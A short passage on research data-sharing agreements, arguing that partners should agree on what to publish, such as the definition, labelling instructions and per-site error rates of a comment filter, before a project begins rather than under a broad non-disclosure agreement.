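Partners can agree on what to publish much more easily before the project starts. Once researchers have received the comments under a broad non-disclosure agreement, they need every partner's consent to share anything, and the partner with the worst results has the most reason to refuse. A narrower agreement could protect comments, people's names and security details, and list what the partners will publish: the definition, the labelling instructions, the names of the sites that use the filter and its error rates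 on each. If some sites refuse to be named, the others should still be free to publish their own results.
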